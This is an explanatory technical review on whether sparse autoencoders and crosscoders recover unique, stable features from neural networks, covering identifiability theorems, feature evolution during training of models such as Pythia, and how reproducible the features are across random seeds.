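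Suppose two models are linearly related, so that f(x) = Az(x) and f′(x) = Rf(x), where z(x) lists the strengths of sparse features and R is an invertible matrix. Then f′(x) = (RA)z(x), so the feature directions change but the strengths stay the same, apart from a constant rescaling of each feature. The two models could therefore share their features under the activation rule even if their directions have nothing in common, provided that z is unique and R doesn't flatten the space so much that the strengths become hard to recover.

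### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Extracting features from a frozen network leaves the same freedom, because Az(x) = (AQ⁻¹)(Qz(x)) for any invertible Q. Without further restrictions, every exact dictionary A therefore has infinitely many exact alternatives. Most of them are much less sparse, however, because Qz(x) mixes the feature strengths in z(x).

The classical theory concerns whether a fixed dictionary gives unique strengths. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the condition in terms of the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation vector has two different descriptions with at most k features each. If one did, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2k rules out.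 Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so for them the guarantee covers only texts with one active feature.

Peng and colleagues extend the question to the dictionary itself. Their postulate is the linear representation hypothesis, f(x) = Az(x), with M features, of which at most K are active in any input, and no negative strengths. To make the strengths recoverable, they require A to be well-behaved, which means that

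‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stronger version of the spark condition. Different sparse lists must produce not only different vectors but vectors a certain distance apart. Peng and colleagues call the features in this dictionary atomic, or atoms for short.

Their first theorem also requires feature strengths to vary enough across inputs. For K = 2, each possible text that involves exactly tennis and England can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of those two features. The condition fails if all the points lie on a finite number of lines through the origin, as they would if England were always exactly half as strong as tennis. In general, for every set of K atoms, the strengths that occur must not all fit into a finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces.

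Theorem 1 then compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that also describes every input exactly and is well-behaved for its own sparsity level. The rival has m directions and uses at most k of them per input. The theorem has the following consequences, depending on m and k.

| Rival's size | k < K | k = K | K < k < 2K | k ≥ 2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m < M | impossible | impossible | impossible | not excluded |
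| m = M | impossible | only the atoms, renumbered | not excluded | not excluded |
| m > M | impossible | not excluded | not excluded | not excluded |

A smaller exact dictionary must therefore use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The theorem can't rule out all larger dictionaries, because an analyst can always add a direction that no text uses.

The proof starts from one set of K atoms, such as tennis, England and final with K = 3. The texts that involve these atoms fill out their three-dimensional subspace so fully that no finite number of smaller subspaces can cover them. The rival has only finitely many sets of k directions, so one of these sets must span the whole subspace, and k can't be less than K. If the rival has the same size and sparsity level as the atoms, its sets of directions correspond one-to-one to sets of atoms. The sets "tennis, England, final" and "tennis,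 France, injury" share only tennis, so their subspaces meet in a single line, the tennis direction, and the rival must also have a direction on that line. Since strengths can't be negative, the rival's direction points the same way. To find how small a rival can be, Peng and colleagues list which of its directions are necessary to build each atom. They prove that if k < 2K, each atom can be matched to a different direction from its list, so the rival needs at least M directions.

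### Dictionaries that are too small

No SAE in practice satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1, because the analyst doesn't know M, the dictionary is probably too small, and the reconstruction is only approximate. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case for dictionaries with m < M units.

Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active in a training text, and number the atoms from most to least frequent. The tail mass T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + … + p_M is the total frequency of the atoms beyond the m-th. Suppose the SAE uses the correct sparsity level K and its average squared error is within a constant factor of the smallest that any well-behaved dictionary of its size could achieve. Then it recovers every atom with

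pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

"Recovers" means that the cosine between some unit's direction and the atom's is above a chosen level, and that some unit, after a suitable cutoff, is active on nearly the same texts as the atom. The constant C depends on this level, on K and γ, on how close the SAE is to the optimum, and on the variety of the training texts, but not on m or M. The theorem's assumptions about variety are that every text has exactly K active atoms, that their strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that whenever one atom is active, any given other atom is absent with probability at least ρ, a fixed number.

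The argument starts with a simple dictionary that contains only the m most frequent atoms. Its error is at most K·T(m), so a near-optimal SAE can't do much worse. If this error is small compared with pᵢ, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most combinations that include atom i. Peng and colleagues then show that a well-reconstructed combination of K atoms must correspond to a set of K units spanning nearly the same subspace. The SAE could otherwise cover the subspace in patches, using different units for different proportions of the same atoms, but the well-behaved condition prevents this by requiring nearby vectors to have similar descriptions. Finally, combinations that share only tennis again single out one unit.

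How many atoms the theorem covers depends on how fast their frequencies fall. Suppose pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², a power law with exponent 2. The sum of 1/j² over all j > m is about 1/m, so the condition becomes

1/i² ≥ C/m, or i ≤ √(m/C).

With C = 1, a dictionary of 10,000 units is guaranteed to recover the 100 most frequent atoms, and one of 1,000,000 units is guaranteed to recover the 1,000 most frequent. As a share of the dictionary, this is a fall from 1% to 0.1%. For any exponent α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α). If α is 1 or less, the tail mass grows without limit as M grows, and the guarantee no longer holds.

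C = 1 is only an illustration, and the proof gives a far larger value. The argument narrows down a region K times, by a factor of at least 16K each time, and then raises the result to the power K + 2, so C is above 10¹⁸⁰ for K = 8. Under the power law with exponent 2 and no limit on the number of atoms, the dictionary would need more than C units before the guarantee covered even the most frequent atom. The theorem therefore explains why frequent atoms should come first and how their number should grow with m, but it doesn't predict how many a real SAE will find.

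Simulations suggest that the true number is much higher than the bound. Peng and colleagues generated vectors of 512 numbers by mixing 8 atoms at a time from a set of 4,096, then trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 units. These recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. With C = 1, the guarantee would cover roughly 24 atoms in a dictionary of 2,048 units. With an exponent of 1.6 and the correct sparsity level, between 93.6% and 96.1% of the units in the smaller dictionaries also had a counterpart with closely correlated activations in every larger one. The simulated data satisfied the postulate by construction, so these results show that the bound is loose but don't test whether real activation vectors consist of atoms.

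### What remains undetermined

Some features stay ambiguous even under the theory's assumptions about the network. For example, tennis and England might always appear together in the training texts. If their proportions are fixed, an analyst can recover only the weighted sum of their two directions. If the proportions vary, the analyst can recover the plane that contains both directions, but may not be able to determine the directions themselves. In either case, the analyst can resolve the ambiguity by adding both texts about tennis elsewhere, such as the French Open, and texts about England that don't involve tennis.

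No additional text can help if one feature implies the other. Every text about tennis is also about sport, so let i be the parent feature "sport" and j the child feature "tennis". For any number c ≥ 0,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + czⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − caᵢ).

The right-hand side describes the same activation vector with a different tennis direction and a different strength for sport. For a text with sport at 0.8 and tennis at 0.6, choosing c = 0.5 raises the strength of sport to 1.1 and subtracts half the sport direction from the tennis direction. No strength becomes negative, and the new description is just as sparse because sport is already active whenever tennis is.

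This ambiguity can change the result of a comparison between dictionaries. If the original directions for sport and tennis are perpendicular, the cosine between the old and new tennis directions is 1/√(1 + c²). This is 0.89 for c = 0.5 but 0.45 for c = 2, well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The well-behaved condition limits c, since a large value makes the new tennis direction almost opposite to sport, but c can still be nonzero. Each feature is active on the same texts in both descriptions, so Theorem 3, Peng and colleagues' version of the recovery principle for parents and children, guarantees only that the SAE recovers when each feature is active, not its direction. The theorem applies to families of one parent and two children, and replaces T(m) with the total frequency of the families beyond the first m/3.

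### How realistic the premises are

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published machine-checked proofs, so the main uncertainty is whether the assumptions hold. They tested several of the theory's predictions on two embedding models, and the results were largely favourable, but these tests don't check each assumption separately.

Exact sparsity is the most basic assumption. It requires a few features to explain each vector completely. A small remainder in every vector would matter most for rare atoms, because Theorem 2 works only if the error is small compared with an atom's frequency. The analyst also has to set the sparsity level without knowing K. Moderate errors in this setting did little harm in the simulations, but a level far below K greatly reduced the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Training will return a dictionary even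 if the vectors aren't sparse combinations at all. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the properties of optimal dictionaries without assuming that sparse features generated the data. A regular, reproducible dictionary is thus possible even if no atoms generated the data.

Richness is too strong to hold literally, because a finite set of texts gives a finite set of points, which a finite number of lines can always cover. For a rival of a given size, a large enough finite number of varied texts would be enough, but they would have to include every set of K atoms. With 100,000 atoms and K = 64, there are about 10²³¹ such sets. Parent-child pairs are a more serious obstacle, because a set that contains tennis but not sport never occurs. One such pair makes Theorem 1 inapplicable, and Peng and colleagues found 114,762 apparent parent-child pairs among the units of their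 largest Gemini dictionary. Theorem 2 needs much less variety, requiring only that any two atoms often appear apart, but parent-child pairs violate this as well.

According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is largely unknown whether real dictionaries meet the condition that any 2k of their directions are linearly independent. A dictionary is guaranteed to meet it if every pair of directions has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. This test is too strict to be useful, because the limit is 0.008 for k = 64, and even random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.018. Random directions can still meet the condition, but this is hard to verify for a particular dictionary. The usual SAE loss doesn't enforce the condition either, so a trained SAE may fall outside the class of dictionaries that Theorem 2 covers.

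Finally, the SAE has to come close to the best possible reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the nearly linear encoder of a typical SAE isn't expressive enough to find the solutions that the classical uniqueness results cover. An analyst can't easily check how much accuracy the SAE loses as a result, because nobody knows the smallest achievable error for a real network. The requirement also gets stricter as the dictionary grows. Once m reaches M, the smallest achievable error is zero, so an SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the smallest must reconstruct every vector perfectly.

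## Whether a network's features settle as training data grows

Identifiability theory concerns what unlimited data could determine. Real networks are trained on a limited amount of text, which developers keep increasing, so it matters in practice whether a tennis feature that an analyst finds today would survive ten times as much training data. In the open models that researchers have followed through training, the overall arrangement of the activation vectors forms early, and most early features persist. But new features keep appearing until late in training, and more general features replace some of the old ones.

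### What "more data" and "settling" can mean

A developer can give a network more data by training it for longer on fresh text, and an analyst can then compare checkpoints from that single run. The developer can also train separate networks on smaller and larger collections of the same kind of text, or broaden the mix, for example by adding French newspapers and legal contracts to English sports news.

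Whether features seem to settle can depend on whether we compare checkpoints from one run, separate networks trained on different amounts of data, or networks trained on broader mixes of data. Later checkpoints have seen more text, but they have also had more weight updates. Developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of a run, so features may stop changing because the weights hardly move, even if more data would still change them. Comparing separate networks avoids this problem, but the networks may differ because of their seeds, and their directions aren't comparable. A broader mix of data changes which features are useful for prediction.

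"Settling" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that no new features appear, that existing features keep their meaning, or that the geometry (the pattern of distances among activation vectors) stops changing. A network that adds a feature for pickleball and leaves the rest unchanged has settled in the second sense but not the first. If all its feature directions rotate together, the features keep their meaning and the distances stay the same, but a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint stops working. If a "tennis" feature splits into "men's tennis" and "women's tennis" features with almost the same direction, the features change but the geometry barely does.

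### A long tail of concepts

New features can keep arriving indefinitely without disturbing the old ones if concepts have a long-tailed distribution, with a few very common concepts and a great many rare ones. Suppose that each text involves one concept, that the i-th most common concept has probability 0.61/i², and that a network learns a feature for a concept once it has seen 1,000 examples. After D texts it has seen concept i about 0.61D/i² times, so it has learned every concept up to

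i = √(0.61D/1,000).

| Texts seen | Features learned | Texts whose concept has no feature yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 24 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 246 | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 2,465 | 0.025% |

Each hundredfold increase in data brings ten times as many features, without limit, and the first 24 never change. The geometry of the vectors, however, is almost complete early on. If all features have equal strength and perpendicular directions, the last column also gives the share of the vectors' average squared length that the missing features would supply. After 100 million texts, that share is only 0.25%.

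Michaud and colleagues proposed this picture in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In their model, a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, or quanta, which the network learns in order of how often they help with prediction. If these frequencies follow a power law, the average loss also falls smoothly as a power law, even though the network learns each quantum abruptly. Studies of checkpoints have since confirmed that networks keep learning new features late in training. They have also found that some features form gradually while others form abruptly, and that older features can change. The simple model includes neither gradual formation nor changes to older features.

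### When features appear

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record. The study covers two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), from Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints each. A Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps of roughly two million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. Ge and colleagues chose 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and trained crosscoders on a middle layer. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 units for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

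A random sample of 50 units from each crosscoder showed two main patterns. Some features exist at random initialization, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. Most others begin to form around step 1,000, after less than 1% of training, and peak at widely different times. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features exist from the start. This can happen because even random weights give different words different vectors, which is almost all that a unit responding to a single word requires.

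The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent token pairs. They concluded that the network first learns these statistics and only then builds features to reduce the loss further. The same turning point appeared in two more Pythia-160M models with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

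Simple features tend to form first. In the larger model, units that respond to the previous token form mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction units, which recognise a repeated sequence and help to continue it (for example, by predicting "Djokovic" when "Novak" appears again), form mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Units that respond throughout a particular kind of context form over a similar period. The network is still acquiring features after 200 billion tokens. The general trend is weaker than these examples suggest. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 units from 1 to 5, the correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

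*Crosscoding Through Time* found a compatible timetable in models with about a billion parameters. Its tests use subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi". Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a range that includes the turning point at step 1,000. Accuracy then stayed level up to the final checkpoint, but new units continued to become important for the task, so level accuracy is poor evidence that the features have settled. Accuracy in OLMo-1B, another open model, levelled off at about 33 billion tokens, yet the model's activation vectors were still changing at 3 trillion.

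### Which features last and which give way

To measure persistence, Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which a unit's decoder vector was longer than 0.3. Most of the units that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This percentage understates their persistence, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. A unit that appears at step 1,000 can last for at most 66% of the checkpoints, so if it lasts for more than 60%, it is missing from at most one of those 21.

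A unit can persist while its direction changes. Most decoder vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to the same units' vectors afterwards. After that step the vectors rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still pointed in clearly similar directions to those they had just after step 1,000. A probe for tennis trained at step 500 would therefore probably fail at step 2,000, but one trained at step 2,000 might keep some of its accuracy to the end of training.

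Features can also lose their role in a computation while the model continues to perform the same task. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues examined sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Units for plural nouns became important first. Later in training, each of three other units, which mark such phrases or their endings, was the largest contributor for a time.

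*Crosscoding Through Time* measures such changes of role directly. For each unit it estimates, from gradients, how much the unit's removal at checkpoint t would change the model's preference for the correct verb. If this effect is Eₜ, the unit's score at t is

|Eₜ| / Σ|Eₛ|,

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the comparison. The following examples come from a crosscoder with 16,384 units that covers three checkpoints of Pythia-1B.

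| What the unit responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first three rows illustrate a shift from fragments of words to grammatical categories. In the last row, the "man" feature may have disappeared and returned, or the network may have encoded it throughout but hardly used it for agreement at 4 billion tokens. The score isn't enough to determine which, because it measures importance for one task.

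In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features merged across languages. At 6 billion tokens, one of the important units responded to main verbs only in English. Later in training, more units responded to the same construction in several languages. For number agreement, the overlap among the ten most important units for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer units with the other languages, and most of Hindi's shared units responded to punctuation or brackets. The long-tail model doesn't predict this kind of merging, because a unit for English verbs isn't rare and should have stayed the same.

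The labels of these units are partly subjective, and the crosscoder represents the last checkpoint worst. When its reconstructions replaced Pythia-1B's real activation vectors, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The early increase is smaller partly because the early model already predicts badly, but the crosscoder may well miss many late features.

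Decoder length can also mislead, because a long decoder vector doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature. In one agreement task, *Crosscoding Through Time* removed important units one at a time at the 128-million and 1-billion-token checkpoints. The ratio of the effects at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the units' relative decoder lengths, compared with 0.93 with the gradient-based score. Decoder length did much better in most other comparisons.

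### How a joint dictionary can suggest continuity

All checkpoints share one set of unit activations, so a late checkpoint can determine when a unit is active, even at an early checkpoint that does not represent the relevant distinction.

Suppose an early network gives all texts about tennis and badminton the same vector r, for "racket sport". Later it encodes tennis along a and badminton along b. A crosscoder can represent this history with two units:

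| Unit | Early decoder vector | Late decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | r | a |
| Badminton | r | b |

The early network couldn't distinguish tennis from badminton. The crosscoder uses the late checkpoint's activations to determine which unit to activate, and it reconstructs both checkpoints' vectors exactly. The tennis unit has a long decoder vector at both checkpoints, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the tennis feature existed from the start and later rotated.

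An accurate history would need three units, with "racket sport" active only early and the other two only late. Training does not favour this solution over the two-unit one, because the total of activation times decoder length is the same for both on any one text. The penalty that Ge and colleagues use also rises more than proportionally with how often a unit is active at a checkpoint, so it slightly favours the two-unit solution, which has no frequently active "racket sport" unit.

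Ge and colleagues discuss whether a crosscoder could wrongly align features. They argue that forcing unrelated features into one unit would activate both together, which would add noise to the reconstruction and make the unit hard to interpret. This argument works well for features that respond to different texts, but it doesn't cover a general feature that later divides into specific ones. They also found that crosscoders reconstruct each checkpoint about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, but the two-unit history would pass this test too.

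Their best evidence comes from probes. For each of the dictionary's 6,144 units, they fitted a separate probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's vectors whether the unit was active. Probe error and decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so a unit's decoder vector tends to be longer at checkpoints where the network encodes something close to the feature. In the racket example, however, an early probe for tennis would do fairly well just by ruling out texts that aren't about racket sports. A stricter test would measure whether the early probe can separate tennis from badminton.

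Ge and colleagues start every checkpoint's decoder from the same random matrix, which could add some continuity between checkpoints. The sharp change of direction at step 1,000 shows that training can overcome this starting point, but it's less clear how much of the slow rotation afterwards reflects the network alone.

Joint dictionaries can also split one lasting feature into several units, which makes it look as if the network discarded the feature and replaced it. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, three units respond to long passages of repeated text, and each exists only during its own stretch of training. When Ge and colleagues looked for similar directions in smaller dictionaries, they found almost exactly one such feature at every checkpoint after step 2,000, whatever the dictionary's size. Larger dictionaries only divided it among more units over the course of training. Ge and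 colleagues suggest that the feature's activation pattern changes subtly during training, and that a large dictionary has room for a separate unit for each version. They saw this splitting rarely, and mainly among units that are active very often.

Applying the final checkpoint's dictionary to earlier checkpoints biases the results towards features appearing late. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, examined 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B in this way, using an SAE with 512 units and k = 1 and about 26,000 exam questions. They kept only units whose automatically written labels were wrong on at most one of ten test questions. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. Concepts from physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the start, while those from history, biology and chemistry showed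 none until about step 10,000.

An SAE trained on the last checkpoint can't reveal features the network has lost, because it has no units for them. It can also miss a feature that an earlier checkpoint encodes along a different direction. These limits make one result from Sawmya and colleagues hard to interpret. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the representation was reorganising or that training had temporarily become less effective. If it was reorganising, the concepts may have stayed in the network throughout. Training separate SAEs on those checkpoints, or probing for the affected topics, could help test this.

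### When separately trained networks come to agree

Researchers can study the geometry of activations without a dictionary. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of image networks and compared their activation vectors during training. Their main measure, the Procrustes score, is the correlation between the two networks' vectors after the rotation or reflection that best lines them up.

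Four standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached most of their agreement with one another within the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Their accuracy kept improving over the ten epochs studied. Networks trained without labels and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also reached most of their agreement in the first epoch. Agreement between the earliest convolutional layers changed little with training, and in some cases fell slightly, because even untrained versions of these layers resemble one another.

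Every epoch after the first repeats the same images, so the experiment shows that agreement doesn't need repeated training on the same data, but it gives little evidence about the effect of another million photographs. The language-model comparison is more informative because it covers a long run on mostly new text. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same sentences through Pythia-160M models with different seeds at 154 checkpoints. Agreement between the models peaked at about 8 to 10 billion tokens, roughly 3% of the way through training, then levelled off or declined slightly while their predictions continued to improve.

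The long-tail example suggests how this result could be consistent with the late-arriving features that Ge and colleagues found, partly in a model of the same size. Rare features contribute so little to the average squared length of the vectors that they would hardly affect a correlation over ordinary sentences. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their measures may miss subtle changes that matter for a task. An early plateau therefore means that the large-scale geometry has settled, but the network's features may still be changing.

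They also argue that shared input statistics and network design cause most of the agreement, since it arises before the networks perform well. Both networks in a pair usually learn the same task, so their comparisons can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the task, which would require varying the tasks.

### Broader data

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this in an artificial setting. The "world" is a list of 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code such as c_1234. Park trained small transformers on different subsets of seven tasks. The answers depend on the cities' coordinates, such as the distance between two cities or the angle that three cities form, but the networks are not given the coordinates.

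When a network was trained on a single task, the geometry of its representation depended on the task. Training on distance questions arranged the cities in thread-like structures, while training on angle questions arranged them on a curved surface. Networks trained on the same task with different seeds could also differ substantially. In the angle network, the representation was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, although the loss continued to fall. This suggests that longer training on the same task wouldn't have removed the differences between seeds.

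Training on more tasks made the networks' representations more similar. Park measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is unaffected by rotations. Among networks with no task in common, average similarity rose when each learned two tasks instead of one. In the later layers it levelled off at about 0.85, and a third task made little difference. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map. One task, judging whether two line segments cross, couldn't be learned alone but could be learned alongside any other.

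Park reads these results as partial support for the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. This fits the theory of linear networks from the previous section, in which a single output left the hidden geometry largely unconstrained. The single-task networks also reached high accuracy, so better performance alone doesn't explain the convergence. However, the experiments covered only one network design, a few seeds per condition and a world made up of points on a map. The list of cities was also fixed, so no rare concepts could appear late.

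Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. Training on angle questions let the network use the new cities in its other tasks as well, while training on distance questions let it use them only for distances. A settled geometry therefore doesn't ensure that further training will fit new items into it correctly.

### Larger training sets of the same kind

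Older evidence, mostly from small image networks, compares networks trained separately on different amounts of data. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, generated 10,000 images of imaginary cells and set aside 15%, 50% or 90% of them for learning features. For each amount, he trained several kinds of model on 20 random resamplings and used Procrustes analysis to align the main dimensions of their features. Individual features had no obvious counterparts across runs. The aligned dimensions were highly unstable with 15% of the images and more stable with larger shares.

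The most stable features in Sankaran's experiment came from a model that compares each image with randomly chosen patches of other images, without training its features. So high stability doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned more. The experiment measures agreement among models given equal amounts of data, so it doesn't establish whether features learned from the small set are still present in a model trained on the large one.

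Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak addressed that question more directly in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable layer, usually a linear one. If the combined network works well, the early layers produce features that the later layers can use. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The 10,000-image network performed better when its early layers were replaced with those of the 25,000-image network.

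The first few layers worked about equally well however much data they were trained on, while the middle layers needed much more data. Bansal and colleagues then trained the first three and last three layers on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of a normally trained network's. This suggests that some layers settle with far less data than others.

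Stitching is a lenient test, however. The better network can have any number of additional or altered features, as long as a linear map can recover what the weaker one used. By CKA, networks trained on different amounts of data could have a similarity of zero even though they stitched together well. Bansal and colleagues also don't state whether the smaller sets of images were subsets of the larger ones.

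Developers usually enlarge networks and data sets together, so the effect of network size also matters. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas and colleagues found that wide networks of different widths have very similar behaviour and internal representations when they train on the same stream of data. For harder tasks such as language modelling, the differences between widths grew later in training.

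A direct test would train several networks of the same design, with different seeds, on each of several collections of text from one source. The collections might hold 10, 30, 100 and 300 billion tokens, each containing the previous one. One version would make a single pass through every collection. Another would give all networks the same number of updates, repeating the smaller collections, to separate the effect of new text from that of longer training. Every run would complete its own learning-rate decay schedule. Further networks could train on 100 billion tokens from a broader mix, to vary the breadth of the text while keeping the amount fixed.

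The analyst would extract features from each network with several SAE seeds and match them by their activations on a common set of texts. Let A(s, t) be the share of features in a network trained on s billion tokens that have a match in another network trained on t billion. Seeds will cause some mismatch even when the networks are trained on equal data, so A(30, 30) is the baseline. If A(30, 300) is just as high, the features learned from 30 billion tokens persist when the data grows tenfold. If A(300, 30) is clearly below A(300, 300), the network trained on 300 billion tokens has features that the one trained on 30 billion lacks. The long-tail model predicts both results, and also that most of the new features will be rare. If features merge as they did in BLOOM, A(30, 300) should be lower than A(30, 30) even for common features.

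A dictionary of fixed size tends to capture frequent features first, so it could miss rare new ones. Probes can check for these features without a dictionary. An analyst could choose 1,000 tennis players, count how often each appears in every training collection, and find the lowest count at which a probe can recognise texts about that player. Removing the direction the probe found would then show whether the network uses it.

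## Whether repeating the extraction gives the same features

To test the extraction separately from the network, researchers train several SAEs on the same frozen network and the same text, changing only the random seed. Any disagreement between the SAEs' features then comes from the extraction. In one of the two best-known studies, pairs of these SAEs shared about 30% of their features; in the other, they shared about 75%.

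### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

Paulo and Belrose obtained the lower figure for Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using dictionaries of 131,000 units. The share was 42% for Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 32,768 units trained on 8 billion tokens of text.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the units in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every unit had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Some units must therefore reappear almost every time and others hardly ever.

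Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for each unit. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and k = 64. For each unit i in one dictionary, they counted the number Xᵢ of other dictionaries that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7, which gives a reappearance rate of

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ/95.

They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features in this kind of SAE were stable and 10% were unstable. Since the overall average rate was about 0.75, the other 38% must have an average rate of around 0.6.

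The average rate is also the share of features that one dictionary has in common with a typical other one, so 75% and 30% measure the same kind of thing. But Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose require a feature's encoder and decoder to both match those of the same feature in the other dictionary. The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The rate also depends on the network and layer. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 22% of features were unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Scoring one set of dictionaries by both rules would show how much of the gap comes from the matching rule.

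### What unstable features contribute

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which removed more activations in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still barely reduced the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs), while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The results were similar when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

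We would expect this if training corrects a direction only as far as that direction affects the loss. A direction that hardly affects reconstruction can stay close to its initial value, which depends on the seed.

Unstable features also tend to respond to the spelling of words more than their meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and kept the descriptions that predicted its activations well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

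But many features that fail to reappear are easy to interpret. One of Paulo and Belrose's units responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The unit matched to it in the other dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single dictionary therefore leaves out meaningful features.

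The removal results are also averages over ordinary text. A feature for the name of a rare disease could be unstable, contribute almost nothing on average, and still determine the output on the few texts that mention the disease.

### Subspaces that recur

The subspaces that unstable features span do recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues took the r directions that best summarise one dictionary's unstable features and found that they captured other dictionaries' unstable features almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary also worked about as well on another.

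Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because all the dictionaries fit the same activation vectors, which vary more in some directions than in others. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore built an artificial example to test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation vector was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK SAEs with different seeds to recover the features.

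The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly under every seed. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the subspaces of the corresponding units were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. This fits the uniqueness theory from earlier, because the dictionary's spark is at most 3 when features share a plane, while uniqueness with eight active features requires a spark above 16.

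But the choice of directions within the plane can't be the whole explanation. A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to 46 degrees away on either side, which is about a quarter of the circle. If each SAE had 20 units in the plane at random angles, the probability that a given unit had a match would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. Each SAE must therefore have fewer units in the plane, or many of its units must have components outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the example demonstrates one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

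### Sparsity and the amount of text

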